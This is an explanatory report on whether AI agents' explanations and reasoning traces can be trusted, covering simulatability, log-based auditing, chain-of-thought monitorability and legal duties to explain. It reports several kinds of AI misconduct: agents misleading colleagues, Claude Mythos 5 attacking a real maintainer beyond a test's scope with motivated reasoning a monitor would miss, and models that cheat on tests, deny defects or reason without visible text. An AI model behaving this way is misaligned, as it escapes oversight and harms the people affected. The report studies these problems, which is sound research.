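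The manager found at least one problem in 26% of audits when checking all four claims. If the trader had made similar claims in both settings, checking one of the four at random should have found a problem in at least 6.5% of audits, but it found none. One possible explanation is that some checks compare two claims and cannot work on a single claim.

Other language-model traders have also been honest when they could have gained by lying. In the firm that Zhang and colleagues simulated, traders based on Llama 3.3 70B reported their positions to a manager who could not see those positions. When the reports could affect how much capital a trader received, the traders misreported in 4 of 1,200 decisions. When a fixed rule set their budgets based on what they had actually done, so lying gained them nothing, they misreported in 23 of 1,200. The traders may not have had much to gain in either case,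 but their few false reports do not look like a response to incentives.

Bańka and Chudziak state in their discussion that a tempted trader deceives more when there are no audits, but their published results for high temptation cover only *q* = 0.3. A direct test would take a trader known to lie for profit, give it many trades that break the limits, and count how many are approved at each level of auditing. The paper instead counts bad approvals as a share of all accepted trades, which makes the rate look lower because about half of the proposals complied by design.

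### What a typed claim can settle

The GPT-4.1 trader was honest, whereas most of the Slack agents misled their colleagues. The models and motives differed, and so did the form of the reasons. Of the 41 Slack agents that made false claims, only 8 invented something outright. The others usually started from a fact, such as real earlier work, and drew a conclusion that other evidence contradicted. A claim such as "Risk is within the limit" is either true or false, so the sender cannot mislead in that way. A fixed list of claims also stops the sender from choosing which subjects to mention.

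The list protects the receiver only on the subjects it covers, and only if someone can find out the truth. In the simulation, an auditor could look up whether the trader meant to hedge, but no real risk manager can do this. A log of positions and orders can confirm the risk and the net delta, but not the intention, which the receiver most needed the agent to explain. Similarly, a company buying shares from the treasury agent could verify that the holding had exceeded 10% of the portfolio and still not know about the headline.

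Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not test a trader that sends unrestricted text without typed claims, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the extra information. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) come closer to this comparison in *Verification Required*. In their game, a sender describes something, such as a used car or a job applicant, and wants the receiver to rate some of its features too highly. The receiver can pay to check some of the claims. The researchers repeated the game under three sets of rules with one pair of models, Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver.

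The sender invented and exaggerated much more when the receiver could check nothing, and the receiver's judgements were the least accurate. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every feature the sender mentioned, the sender invented almost nothing but left out unfavourable features instead, and the receiver's judgements were the most accurate. The version without checks also removed a small charge for each claim, which may have encouraged the sender to claim more. Other pairs of models might behave differently.

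A receiver can respond to such omissions by treating a missing claim as bad news. Economic theory predicts that this works when evidence is easy to provide, because any seller with a good car would show the inspection report. The rule that rejected silent traders follows the same logic. Treating silence as bad news is less fair when the sender has a legitimate reason for it, as Alice's agent did.

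## Do explanations help people predict and check what an agent does?

An explanation of the share sale could help the finance director predict what the agent will do the next time a holding grows too large. It could also help her check whether this sale was proper. An explanation can help with one and not the other, so the two uses need separate tests.

### Predicting related cases

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a language model's explanations help an observer predict its answers. The model answers a question and explains its answer. The observer then predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. Both times, the observer knows the original question and the model's answer to it. If the explanation reveals how the model decides, seeing it should make the observer's predictions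 more accurate.

Their measure is Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), where simulatability means how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour. If *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them, then

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) ÷ (1 − *A*₀)

NSG is the number of errors that explanations remove, minus any new ones they cause, divided by the number of errors the observer made without explanations. A score of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with explanations, 0 means the explanations did not change accuracy, and a negative score means they made predictions less accurate.

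Suppose an observer knows that the treasury agent sold its whole stake when the stake was over the 10% limit, and has to predict what the agent will do on 100 other mornings.

| Mornings | Holding | Bad headline | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Under the limit | Sometimes | Keeps the stake |
| 20 | Over the limit | No | Sells the excess |
| 20 | Over the limit | Yes | Sells everything |

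Without an explanation, the observer might predict a full sale every morning and be right on 20 mornings. After reading that the agent sold because the holding had passed the limit, the observer would predict a full sale only on the 40 mornings when the holding was over the limit, and would be right on 80 mornings overall. NSG is then (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.75.

That would be an excellent score, even though the explanation leaves out the headline. The observer would be wrong only on the 20 mornings when the holding was over the limit and there was no bad news.

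Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the models make predictions about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The two questions in a pair differ in at most two features, such as the patient's age, and both come from the dataset, which keeps the changes realistic. The seventh dataset consists of moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. The results are averages over five language models that acted as observers.

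| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations helped observers for all 18 models, though they helped least for the two smallest Qwen models and the smallest Gemma model. Beyond a modest size, larger models did not give better explanations. For the best models, explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors, but the observers were still wrong in nearly one case in five.

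The explanations that the Qwen models wrote for users helped observers more than the same models' private reasoning did. The private reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so observers may have had trouble finding the relevant part of the reasoning. The models also had instructions to name the important features in their explanations, but no such instructions for their reasoning. A short rationale may therefore help people predict what an agent will do better than the full trace does.

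### Good predictions despite omissions

In one of the moral dilemmas, a vehicle will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. The explanation did not mention gender. But when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and hit the men.

An observer who believed that explanation would predict correctly in many other dilemmas but fail in those where gender determines the decision. NSG averages over both kinds of case, so a model can still score high when its decisions depend on influences that its explanations leave out, like those revealed by planted cues. Scores also vary widely by subject. Across all models, NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

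After reading the explanation, all five observers made the wrong prediction in roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations egregiously unfaithful. That label is a little harsh, because the count apparently includes cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation. Some errors are also unavoidable, since models can give different answers to the same question. Even an observer that knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of only 77.8%.

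The results for six of the seven datasets gave little sign that models are least open about sensitive characteristics. In the income questions, changing a person's level of education made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age did not. Changing whether a cancer patient had received radiation therapy also made a misleading explanation more likely. The models may simply be bad at describing how they use such facts.

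Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help because they draw on information about the model's own decisions. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers conclude that models have some access to their own decision-making that an outsider lacks.

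An agent's own explanations help observers consistently more than another model's, but the difference is small. About nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model that had taken no part in the decision. Models with similar training may give the facts similar weight, so one model can often guess another's reasons well. An observer can therefore gain a lot from an explanation that is only a guess.

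In a summary of the work, Mayne and colleagues stress that NSG asks whether an explanation describes a model's reasoning, regardless of whether the text helped to produce the answer. It therefore suits stated rationales and after-the-fact accounts, which interventions on private reasoning cannot test. They present it as a replacement for planted-cue tests, because recent models seldom follow the obvious cues those tests used. (Gema and colleagues' results show that subtler cues about the user still had silent effects in 2026.)

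Each question in the study involved a single decision with two possible answers. An agent makes many decisions in a row, and changing one detail can send it to a different website or tool. An explanation of the original run may then no longer apply.

### Checking a refund

To check an action, a reader has to compare the explanation with the execution log, which can be too long and technical for most people when the agent has run for a long time. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns the log, including any text the agent wrote during the run, into a structured report and then into a short plain-language summary.

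The method first splits the agent's goal into requirements that someone could check one at a time. At each step, it records three facts about every requirement:

- **Commitment:** whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as met.
- **Internal evidence:** whether the agent's own text, such as its reasoning or the inputs it gives to a tool, supports the requirement.
- **External evidence:** whether a result from a tool supports it.

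For example, a customer might ask a shop's refund agent for €80 back. The shop refunds only paid orders, so one requirement is that the payment is confirmed. The agent looks up the order, and the tool returns the item, price and delivery date, but nothing about the payment. The agent then issues the refund, which commits it to the view that the customer has paid.

Three yes-or-no facts can combine in eight ways, and Vineis and colleagues give each combination a label.

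| Agent acts as if the payment is confirmed | Its own text supports this | A tool result supports this | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine Gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition |

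In the first four rows, the agent's behaviour agrees with the evidence. The last four are mismatches, which the method reports as possible problems.

The refund agent lost the shop €80 by issuing a refund without any sign that the customer ever paid. If the agent wrote nothing about the payment, the label is Ungrounded, and an auditor would see a mismatch. But if it wrote "Payment confirmed, issuing refund" before it acted, the label becomes Self Grounded, which counts as agreement even though nothing supports the agent's statement.

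Self Grounded is a reasonable label for something the agent can establish by itself, such as the total price of an order, but it is not enough for a fact about the outside world. A shop that used this method could avoid the problem by accepting only external evidence for requirements such as payment, identity and delivery. Even then, the method would not detect a wrong answer from a payment tool, because it compares the agent's behaviour with the logged evidence without checking whether that evidence is true.

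### How accurate were the reports?

This method relies partly on language models, which could introduce errors of their own. Vineis and colleagues limit this risk in several ways. The model that extracts commitments and evidence must cite a specific place in the log for each one. An ordinary program rejects references that don't exist or are of the wrong kind, and it also assigns the labels. The model that writes the final account receives only the finished report, not the log.

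The researchers applied the method to 548 runs in which three kinds of agent answered questions, most of them with tools such as web search and a calculator. None of the runs involved payments or trades. Human annotators built reference reports by hand from the logs of 32 runs. The method's reports matched 81.6% of the reference entries on average. When the same language model filled in the whole report at once, its reports matched 6.1%.

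The second figure looks worse than it is, because an entry counted as wrong if any detail differed, including the reference to the log. But the method clearly kept much better records. Its average was 90.4% for one kind of agent and 64.4% for another, whose logs were mainly reasoning and did not show separate tool calls. There were only eight runs of the second kind, but the result suggests that what a company chooses to log limits how well anyone can explain its agents later.

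People also rated the plain-language accounts, judging all 32 from the full method at least partly faithful to the run. They were satisfied with 97% of them overall. For comparison, the researchers had the language model write accounts directly from the logs. People judged 73% of these complete but 46% unfaithful, and were satisfied with 31% overall. Many of the direct accounts evidently seemed thorough but were wrong about what the agent had done.

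### Human readers and model readers

The people who rated these accounts could compare them with a reference built from the log. The finance director and the refund customer usually can't, so they would find it much harder to notice a false account.

A second language model also rated the accounts, much more favorably than people did. Of the 23 direct accounts that both had rated, people rated 22% satisfactory overall and the model rated 83% satisfactory. Across all the accounts, the model gave a negative overall rating to only 11 of the 33 that people had rated negatively. It did much better at judging faithfulness when it could compare an account with the method's structured report, identifying 14 of the 16 accounts that people considered unfaithful.

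Mayne and colleagues' results may not apply to people, because all their observers were language models. A model processes every word of an explanation and can go through thousands of explanations this way. It may also share background knowledge, or even training data, with the model it is predicting. People might gain more from explanations than these observers did, because they start with less idea of how a language model decides, or less, because they skim.

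Neither study measured over-trust, which is the main danger for a human reader. Vineis and colleagues cite a warning from Ehsan and colleagues that displaying a model's reasoning can create an illusion of explainability. In a direct test, participants would approve or stop a series of refunds, some of them unjustified, and half the participants would also see the agent's explanation. If that half approved more of the unjustified refunds than the others, the explanations would have made them worse supervisors, even if they found the text clear and satisfying.

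The test would also need enough justified refunds. If an explanation made people suspicious of everything, they would stop every bad refund but be no better at telling good ones from bad.

### Finding where a run went wrong

A developer who knows that a run failed needs to find out where it went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-5 read the logs of agents' runs and mark six kinds of fault, without telling it which runs had succeeded. On 50 customer-service tasks for an airline, the fault most closely associated with failure was losing track of the situation. An agent with this fault might try to change a booking it had already cancelled.

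GPT-5 found this fault in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. The agent completed 37.5% of the tasks in which it lost track and 73.5% of the others, a difference of 36 percentage points. (The abstract reports this as a 49% drop, relative to the higher rate.) These percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but elsewhere the paper reports 28 and 22, so some of the figures must be wrong.

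Even if the figures are correct, they do not show that losing track caused the failures, since a complicated request could cause both. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%), perhaps because agents often recovered from them. A developer could test whether a particular fault caused a failure by correcting the agent's information at that point and rerunning the rest of the task.

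Chaduvula and colleagues also tried a standard statistical method for ranking the factors behind a prediction. It showed which faults tended to accompany failure across all the runs, but not what had gone wrong in any single run. Reading a run's log was more useful for diagnosing that run, if the reader was competent. Vineis and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, TRAIL, on which leading models were still unreliable at finding and diagnosing failures in agents' logs.

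Chaduvula and colleagues propose delivering every explanation with the evidence for it and some indication of its reliability. For the refund, this would mean attaching the tool result that confirms the payment and noting whether the agent makes the same decision when someone reruns the case.

### What a log cannot show

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, surveyed 71 works on execution provenance, their term for the field that traces how an agent's outputs came about. They represent a run as a network of documents, messages, tool results and actions, with links showing how these relate. The kinds of link include support and influence, which are easy to confuse. Evidence supports an action if it justifies that action, and influences it if the agent would have acted differently without the evidence. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an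 action without justifying it.

The survey also separates links by where they come from, which determines how far an auditor can rely on them. The treasury sale includes links from all three origins.

| Link | Where it comes from | Term in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| The news tool returned the downgrade headline | The system recorded it | Instrumented |
| The agent sold because of the 10% limit | The agent wrote it | Declared |
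| The headline turned a partial sale into a full one | An engineer reran the morning without the headline | Inferred |

A log contains links of the first kind and may include the agent's statements of the second. It does not contain the third kind, because it records only what happened, not what would have happened otherwise. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can show that one agent sent another a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. Any claim that an agent or step was responsible for an outcome therefore needs evidence beyond the log.

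Logs can still rule out some explanations, such as the treasury agent's account of comparing fees, but they cannot show why an agent chose as it did.

The log might also have been altered. Wang and colleagues looked at how existing systems protect their logs and found no descriptions of safeguards that would reveal later changes. If a customer disputes a refund decision, the company usually holds the only copy of the log, and the customer has to trust that nobody has changed it.

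### Replaying an incident

An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows that replays can add to the record. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer who had no connection to the test. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team first spotted the problem in system records, which showed unusual data leaving its research systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

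In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. Someone who read only the record could conclude that it had made an honest mistake. If it had, information that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its progress and continues from that summary. The researchers produced a summary for the moment just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the agent was on the real internet. They then had Mythos 5 continue the task, using a simulator to supply all the tool results so that the model's actions could not affect anyone. Separately, they gave Mythos 5 the same summaries and asked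 whether an attack would be within the scope of the test and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it went on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The added facts changed the model's answers but not its actions, which an honest mistake doesn't explain well. The order not to attack affected its actions much more than the facts about the maintainer did. The original record showed neither result, since it contained only one version of events and the reason the model gave.

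The replays do not rule out that the idea of a simulation played a part. While working on the task, Mythos 5 sometimes insisted that the maintainer was simulated even though its summary clearly stated otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that favours whatever conclusion lets the model continue with its task. When questioned directly, for example, the model argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all in favour of the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

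Mythos 5 gave such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks is the cause, but say they don't know enough about the model's training to confirm this.

Asking the models directly would have been a poor way to predict what they would do. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

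The reasoning that the models wrote during the task was also an unreliable warning. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitor would probably not have flagged a separate incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

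The replays were limited because the models continued from an edited summary rather than their full history, and sometimes suspected that the tool results were artificial. GPT-6 Astra suspected this so often that the researchers left it out of the experiment. The researchers also relied heavily on text from the models they were investigating, and had no sure way to verify it. They still describe the reasoning traces as crucial to understanding the incident, since without the traces nobody would have known which belief to test.

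The traces also suggested what the models might do in other situations. In a further evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 reached the last stage of its attack in 60% of runs. When it stopped earlier, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. If those reasons are accurate, removing the obstacles should make Mythos 5 attack more often and have little effect on Opus 5. Researchers could test this in the same scenarios.

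## Will reasoning traces stay readable?

Mythos 5 wrote in plain English that its target was a simulated character, so Järviniemi and colleagues could test whether it really believed this. Developers train reasoning models mainly to get answers right, so a readable trace is largely a by-product, and later models may not produce one.

In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gave two reasons why traces are readable. Models learn language from human writing, so they tend to use words with their ordinary meanings when they reason. They also need written steps for hard problems. The group described four developments that could change this:

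- More training that rewards only correct answers could pull the reasoning away from ordinary English, since nothing in the reward favours clear writing.
- Developers could train the reasoning itself, for example to be shorter or to contain nothing offensive.
- Training the final answers to look good could change the reasoning too, because the same model writes both.
- New designs could let models reason in lists of numbers instead of words.

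Much of the research since then measures monitorability. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It requires less than faithfulness, since a trace that reveals a planned fraud is useful even if it omits the motive. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two aspects of monitorability, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the output). A trace can lose coverage, and so become less useful, even if every sentence in it stays clear.

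### Solving problems without writing

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties behind monitorability weakened in AISI's tests of new models, some of them faster than AISI had expected. One test used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. (These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the models took.)

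Many business decisions need much less reasoning than that, and a model like Astra would hardly need to write down the treasury agent's reasons. It might still do so out of habit, but further training could change a habit more easily than something the model needs to do. Probes have found answers that exist before the written reasoning, mostly on easy questions, but these could become common on harder questions too.

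In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of this change in pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. They used two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing its steps down, and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. A high score on either suggests that the model will be harder to monitor.

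Some changes in architecture made models better at reasoning without text, and so did lower perplexity after pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next, so a model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity may help because people often write down a result without the working, and a model can predict such a result only by computing it internally.

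Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with reasoning without text, and urges all leading developers to publish the figures for their own models. A correlation across models alone cannot show that perplexity is the cause, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

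If better prediction is the cause, the problem will be harder to avoid than the four developments on the 2025 list. A developer can choose not to train the reasoning text or adopt a new design, but predicting text well is the whole aim of pretraining, and a developer that stopped improving it would fall behind competitors.

### The dispute over Astra

Safety researchers said in September 2026 that Astra reasoned less in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his co-authors had asked developers in the 2025 paper to measure monitorability and publish the results.

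Many people blamed Astra's architecture. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Astra was a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces the next word. A model that runs 50 layers twice can take up to 100 steps in a row without writing anything.

*万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, summarises two replies. Pachocki said that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, argued that Astra's traces were shorter because a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He pointed out that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more text than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and that nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using less text.

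Raschka is right that a short trace can be as informative as a long one. But fewer mistakes would not explain why Astra can do so much more without writing any text, and OpenAI acknowledges in the model's documentation that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Pachocki's figure suggests that loops are not the main cause either. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, much of its improvement probably comes from making better use of each layer, which would fit the finding about perplexity.

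Outsiders cannot tell whether reasoning traces will stay readable because they don't know how the models work inside. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that developers work with outside evaluators to publish verified reports on how many consecutive reasoning steps their models can take without showing them in the trace. The evaluators would not have to see the models' designs. Interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements could be enough.

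### Controlling the reasoning text

Models may start shaping their traces to suit whoever reads them. Researchers estimate how well models can do this by giving them harmless instructions about their reasoning, such as to write it all in lowercase, and counting how often they comply.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reported reassuring results from tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. The leading models followed instructions about their reasoning in only 0.1 to 15.4% of traces. The traces often mentioned the failure to comply, but the models still didn't comply. Telling the models that their reasoning was being monitored raised compliance only slightly.

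The November study is less reassuring, and it seems to conflict with the March study on the effect of reinforcement learning. In March, a small open model's control score fell by a factor of more than ten during reinforcement learning. In November, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could increase control, as could training on text written by models. The reinforcement learning in the March example covered only mathematics, where the reward depends on the answer and not on following instructions about style. Training on more varied tasks might have the opposite effect, so the amount of reinforcement learning alone may be a poor guide to what will happen to the traces.

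AISI's December findings fall between the two. According to 凤凰网, recent models follow instructions about their reasoning better than earlier ones, but still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found in March that models' control over their reasoning declined as it got longer. Agents on long tasks may therefore be easier to monitor in this respect than agents that make quick decisions.

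All these tests measure whether a model can control its reasoning when asked. AISI gives no figures for how often models do so in ordinary use. The March study could not show that traces would stay informative, because it didn't test how much the models could do without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that low control alone does not guarantee that a model is easy to monitor.

### Pressure to look good and to be short

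A company might want to train an agent's reasoning to look careful or to leave out anything embarrassing. Such training could remove the sentences that reveal a problem without removing the problem. OpenAI's policy is therefore to avoid scoring its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it accidentally scored the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused.

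Training that rewards good reasoning steps could also make models safer, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The brief adds that such training may be the right choice even if it makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

Companies also have a commercial reason to shorten reasoning, because every word takes computing time. To measure how this affects the traces, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to reach correct answers with less reasoning. They then had another language model rate the traces' coverage and legibility from 0 to 4. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

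| Questions | Before shortening | After 200 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.794 | 3.480 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.869 | 3.628 |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 3.958 | 3.872 |

The losses are small for such a large cut in length. On the science questions, the average trace shrank from 71 sentences to 24, while its score fell by 8%.

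The shorter reasoning also seemed to affect the answers almost as much as the longer reasoning did. Anwar and colleagues counted the traces in which at least one passage clearly changed the probability of the final answer, by at least 10 percentage points. The share fell from 41.9% to 37.4%, which could be due to chance. At least by this measure, shortening reasoning doesn't always make it much less faithful.

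However, the judge that assigns the monitorability scores could give full marks for coverage to a valid argument that leaves out the decisive fact, like many of the arguments in Richards and colleagues' experiment.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues then tried to make traces more informative by rewarding reasoning that helps to predict the model's own output. They used no monitor in training, because rewarding a model whenever a monitor understands its reasoning could teach it to satisfy that particular monitor.

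They measured this with conditional mutual information. If *X* is the prompt, *Z* the reasoning and *O* the output, then

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *H*(*O* | *X*) − *H*(*O* | *X*, *Z*)

where *H* is uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain a reader is about the output after seeing only the prompt, and the second is how uncertain the reader still is after seeing the reasoning as well. Suppose the treasury agent, given the same prompt, sells everything half the time and only the excess half the time. A reader of the prompt then has one bit of uncertainty, like someone waiting for a coin toss. Reasoning that always reveals which sale will follow provides one bit of information. Reasoning that says "Over the limit. Sell." in both cases provides none.

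In practice, the model writes several traces for the same prompt. The reward for each trace is

*r* = ln *p*(output | its own trace) − ln *p̄*(output)

where *p̄* is the average probability of that output across all the traces for that prompt. (The method also divides by the length of the output.) Suppose the treasury agent writes four traces, two that lead to a full sale and two that lead to a partial one. If a full sale has a probability of 0.9 after each of the first two and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.5. A trace that led to a full sale then earns ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.59. If all four traces are equally vague, the probability is 0.5 after each of them and the reward is ln 1, which is 0.

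Two further rules limit side effects. The most informative quarter of traces get no extra reward for becoming more informative, so the training concentrates on the vague ones. The training also penalizes the model if a given trace starts to lead to different outputs than before, which discourages it from giving ordinary words a private meaning.

Training the shortened version of GPT-OSS-120B this way recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in text. On the mathematics questions it recovered only 23.6%. Simply rewarding longer reasoning did about as well here, so the shortened model is not the best evidence for the method.

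Two models with worse problems provide a stronger test. One, a coding model, often cheated by writing programs that passed only the tests it could see. The other, a customer-support model, denied product defects. Both had learned to keep their misconduct out of their reasoning.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Monitor caught the cheating | 1.4% | 37.4% |
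| Support model denied a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Monitor caught the denial | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Rewarding the coding model for length alone raised the monitor's success rate only to 3.9%, although the traces were about as long as those from the full method. The monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained after the full method.

The training also changed what the models did. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where a model acts as before but its reasoning now shows why, from replacement, where it both reasons and acts differently. Most of the coding model's improvement was replacement. That is welcome if the model was cheating, but a company that used this training to understand an existing agent might change the agent's decisions.

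The method also rewards prediction, which is only part of explanation. In the treasury case, the headline is in the prompt, so it is the same for all four traces. A trace containing the sentence "I will sell the entire stake" predicts the sale perfectly and earns a high reward, even if it never mentions the headline. Anwar and colleagues checked for a crude version of this problem by deleting places where the reasoning copied the final answer, and the benefit to monitors hardly changed. In the coding and customer-support tests, the reasoning also had more influence on the output after training. In a third set of tests, on harmful requests, its influence did not increase, although monitors still predicted the responses better. The finance director could therefore get a clearer statement of what the agent was about to do and still need to ask for a rerun to learn why.

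Anwar and colleagues have not yet applied the method to agents that take many steps, where comparing alternative traces takes a lot of compute. They also do not know how much of the gains would remain after further training, or if models became better at reasoning without text.

### Full reasoning or a summary

The finance director may never see the text that these studies examine. OpenAI began hiding its models' original reasoning with o1 in 2024 and showed users a summary instead. Google and Anthropic introduced summaries for their models in 2025. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still read everything it writes.

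A summary can omit a cause even when the agent's reasoning included it. Suppose the treasury agent's reasoning had included the line "Downgrade this morning, better to get out completely" among 200 lines about limits and prices. A summary might include only the agent's comparison of the holding with the limit and the sale. The finance director could not tell from this whether the agent or the summary had left out the downgrade, and might wrongly conclude that the agent's reasoning was incomplete.

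Summaries can still be useful as explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, short explanations helped observers predict the Qwen models' answers better than the long private reasoning did, and a good summary might do the same. Someone who has only a summary can rerun the agent with different inputs, but they cannot edit, swap or resample the original reasoning to see whether the action depends on it.

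Korbak and colleagues warn that publishing the full reasoning would put developers under pressure to train it to look safe, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputation, and that the text might become less informative as a result. They do not recommend for or against publishing. A company could reduce that pressure by showing users summaries and keeping the full text for investigators, who could at least check whether a summary had left out the decisive line.

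## Can a trace meet a legal duty to explain?

A company may owe reasons to a person its agent has turned down, records to a regulator, and evidence to a court examining what the company knew or intended. The law sets a different standard for each, though the company might use the same reasoning text for all three.

### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a woman who earns €2,600 a month asks her bank for a loan with repayments of €260 a month. She already repays €780 on other debts. The bank's agent reads her application and bank statements and writes: "New total €1,040, 40% of income. Above 35% we lend only to strong applicants. Not strong enough. Refuse." It then sends her a letter explaining that repayments would take too much of her income.

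The statements also show three small payments to a betting site, which the agent never mentions. An engineer reruns the decision 100 times on each of three versions of the application. The agent approves the original in 6 runs and the version without the betting payments in 88. The third version keeps the betting payments but halves the loan, which brings the total down to 35% of income, and the agent approves it in 9 runs.

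So every figure in the letter is correct, but an applicant who believed it would ask for half the money and almost certainly be refused again. (Arcuschin and colleagues found real models leaving influential details out of loan decisions, though the effects were much smaller.)

### What the bank must tell her in Europe

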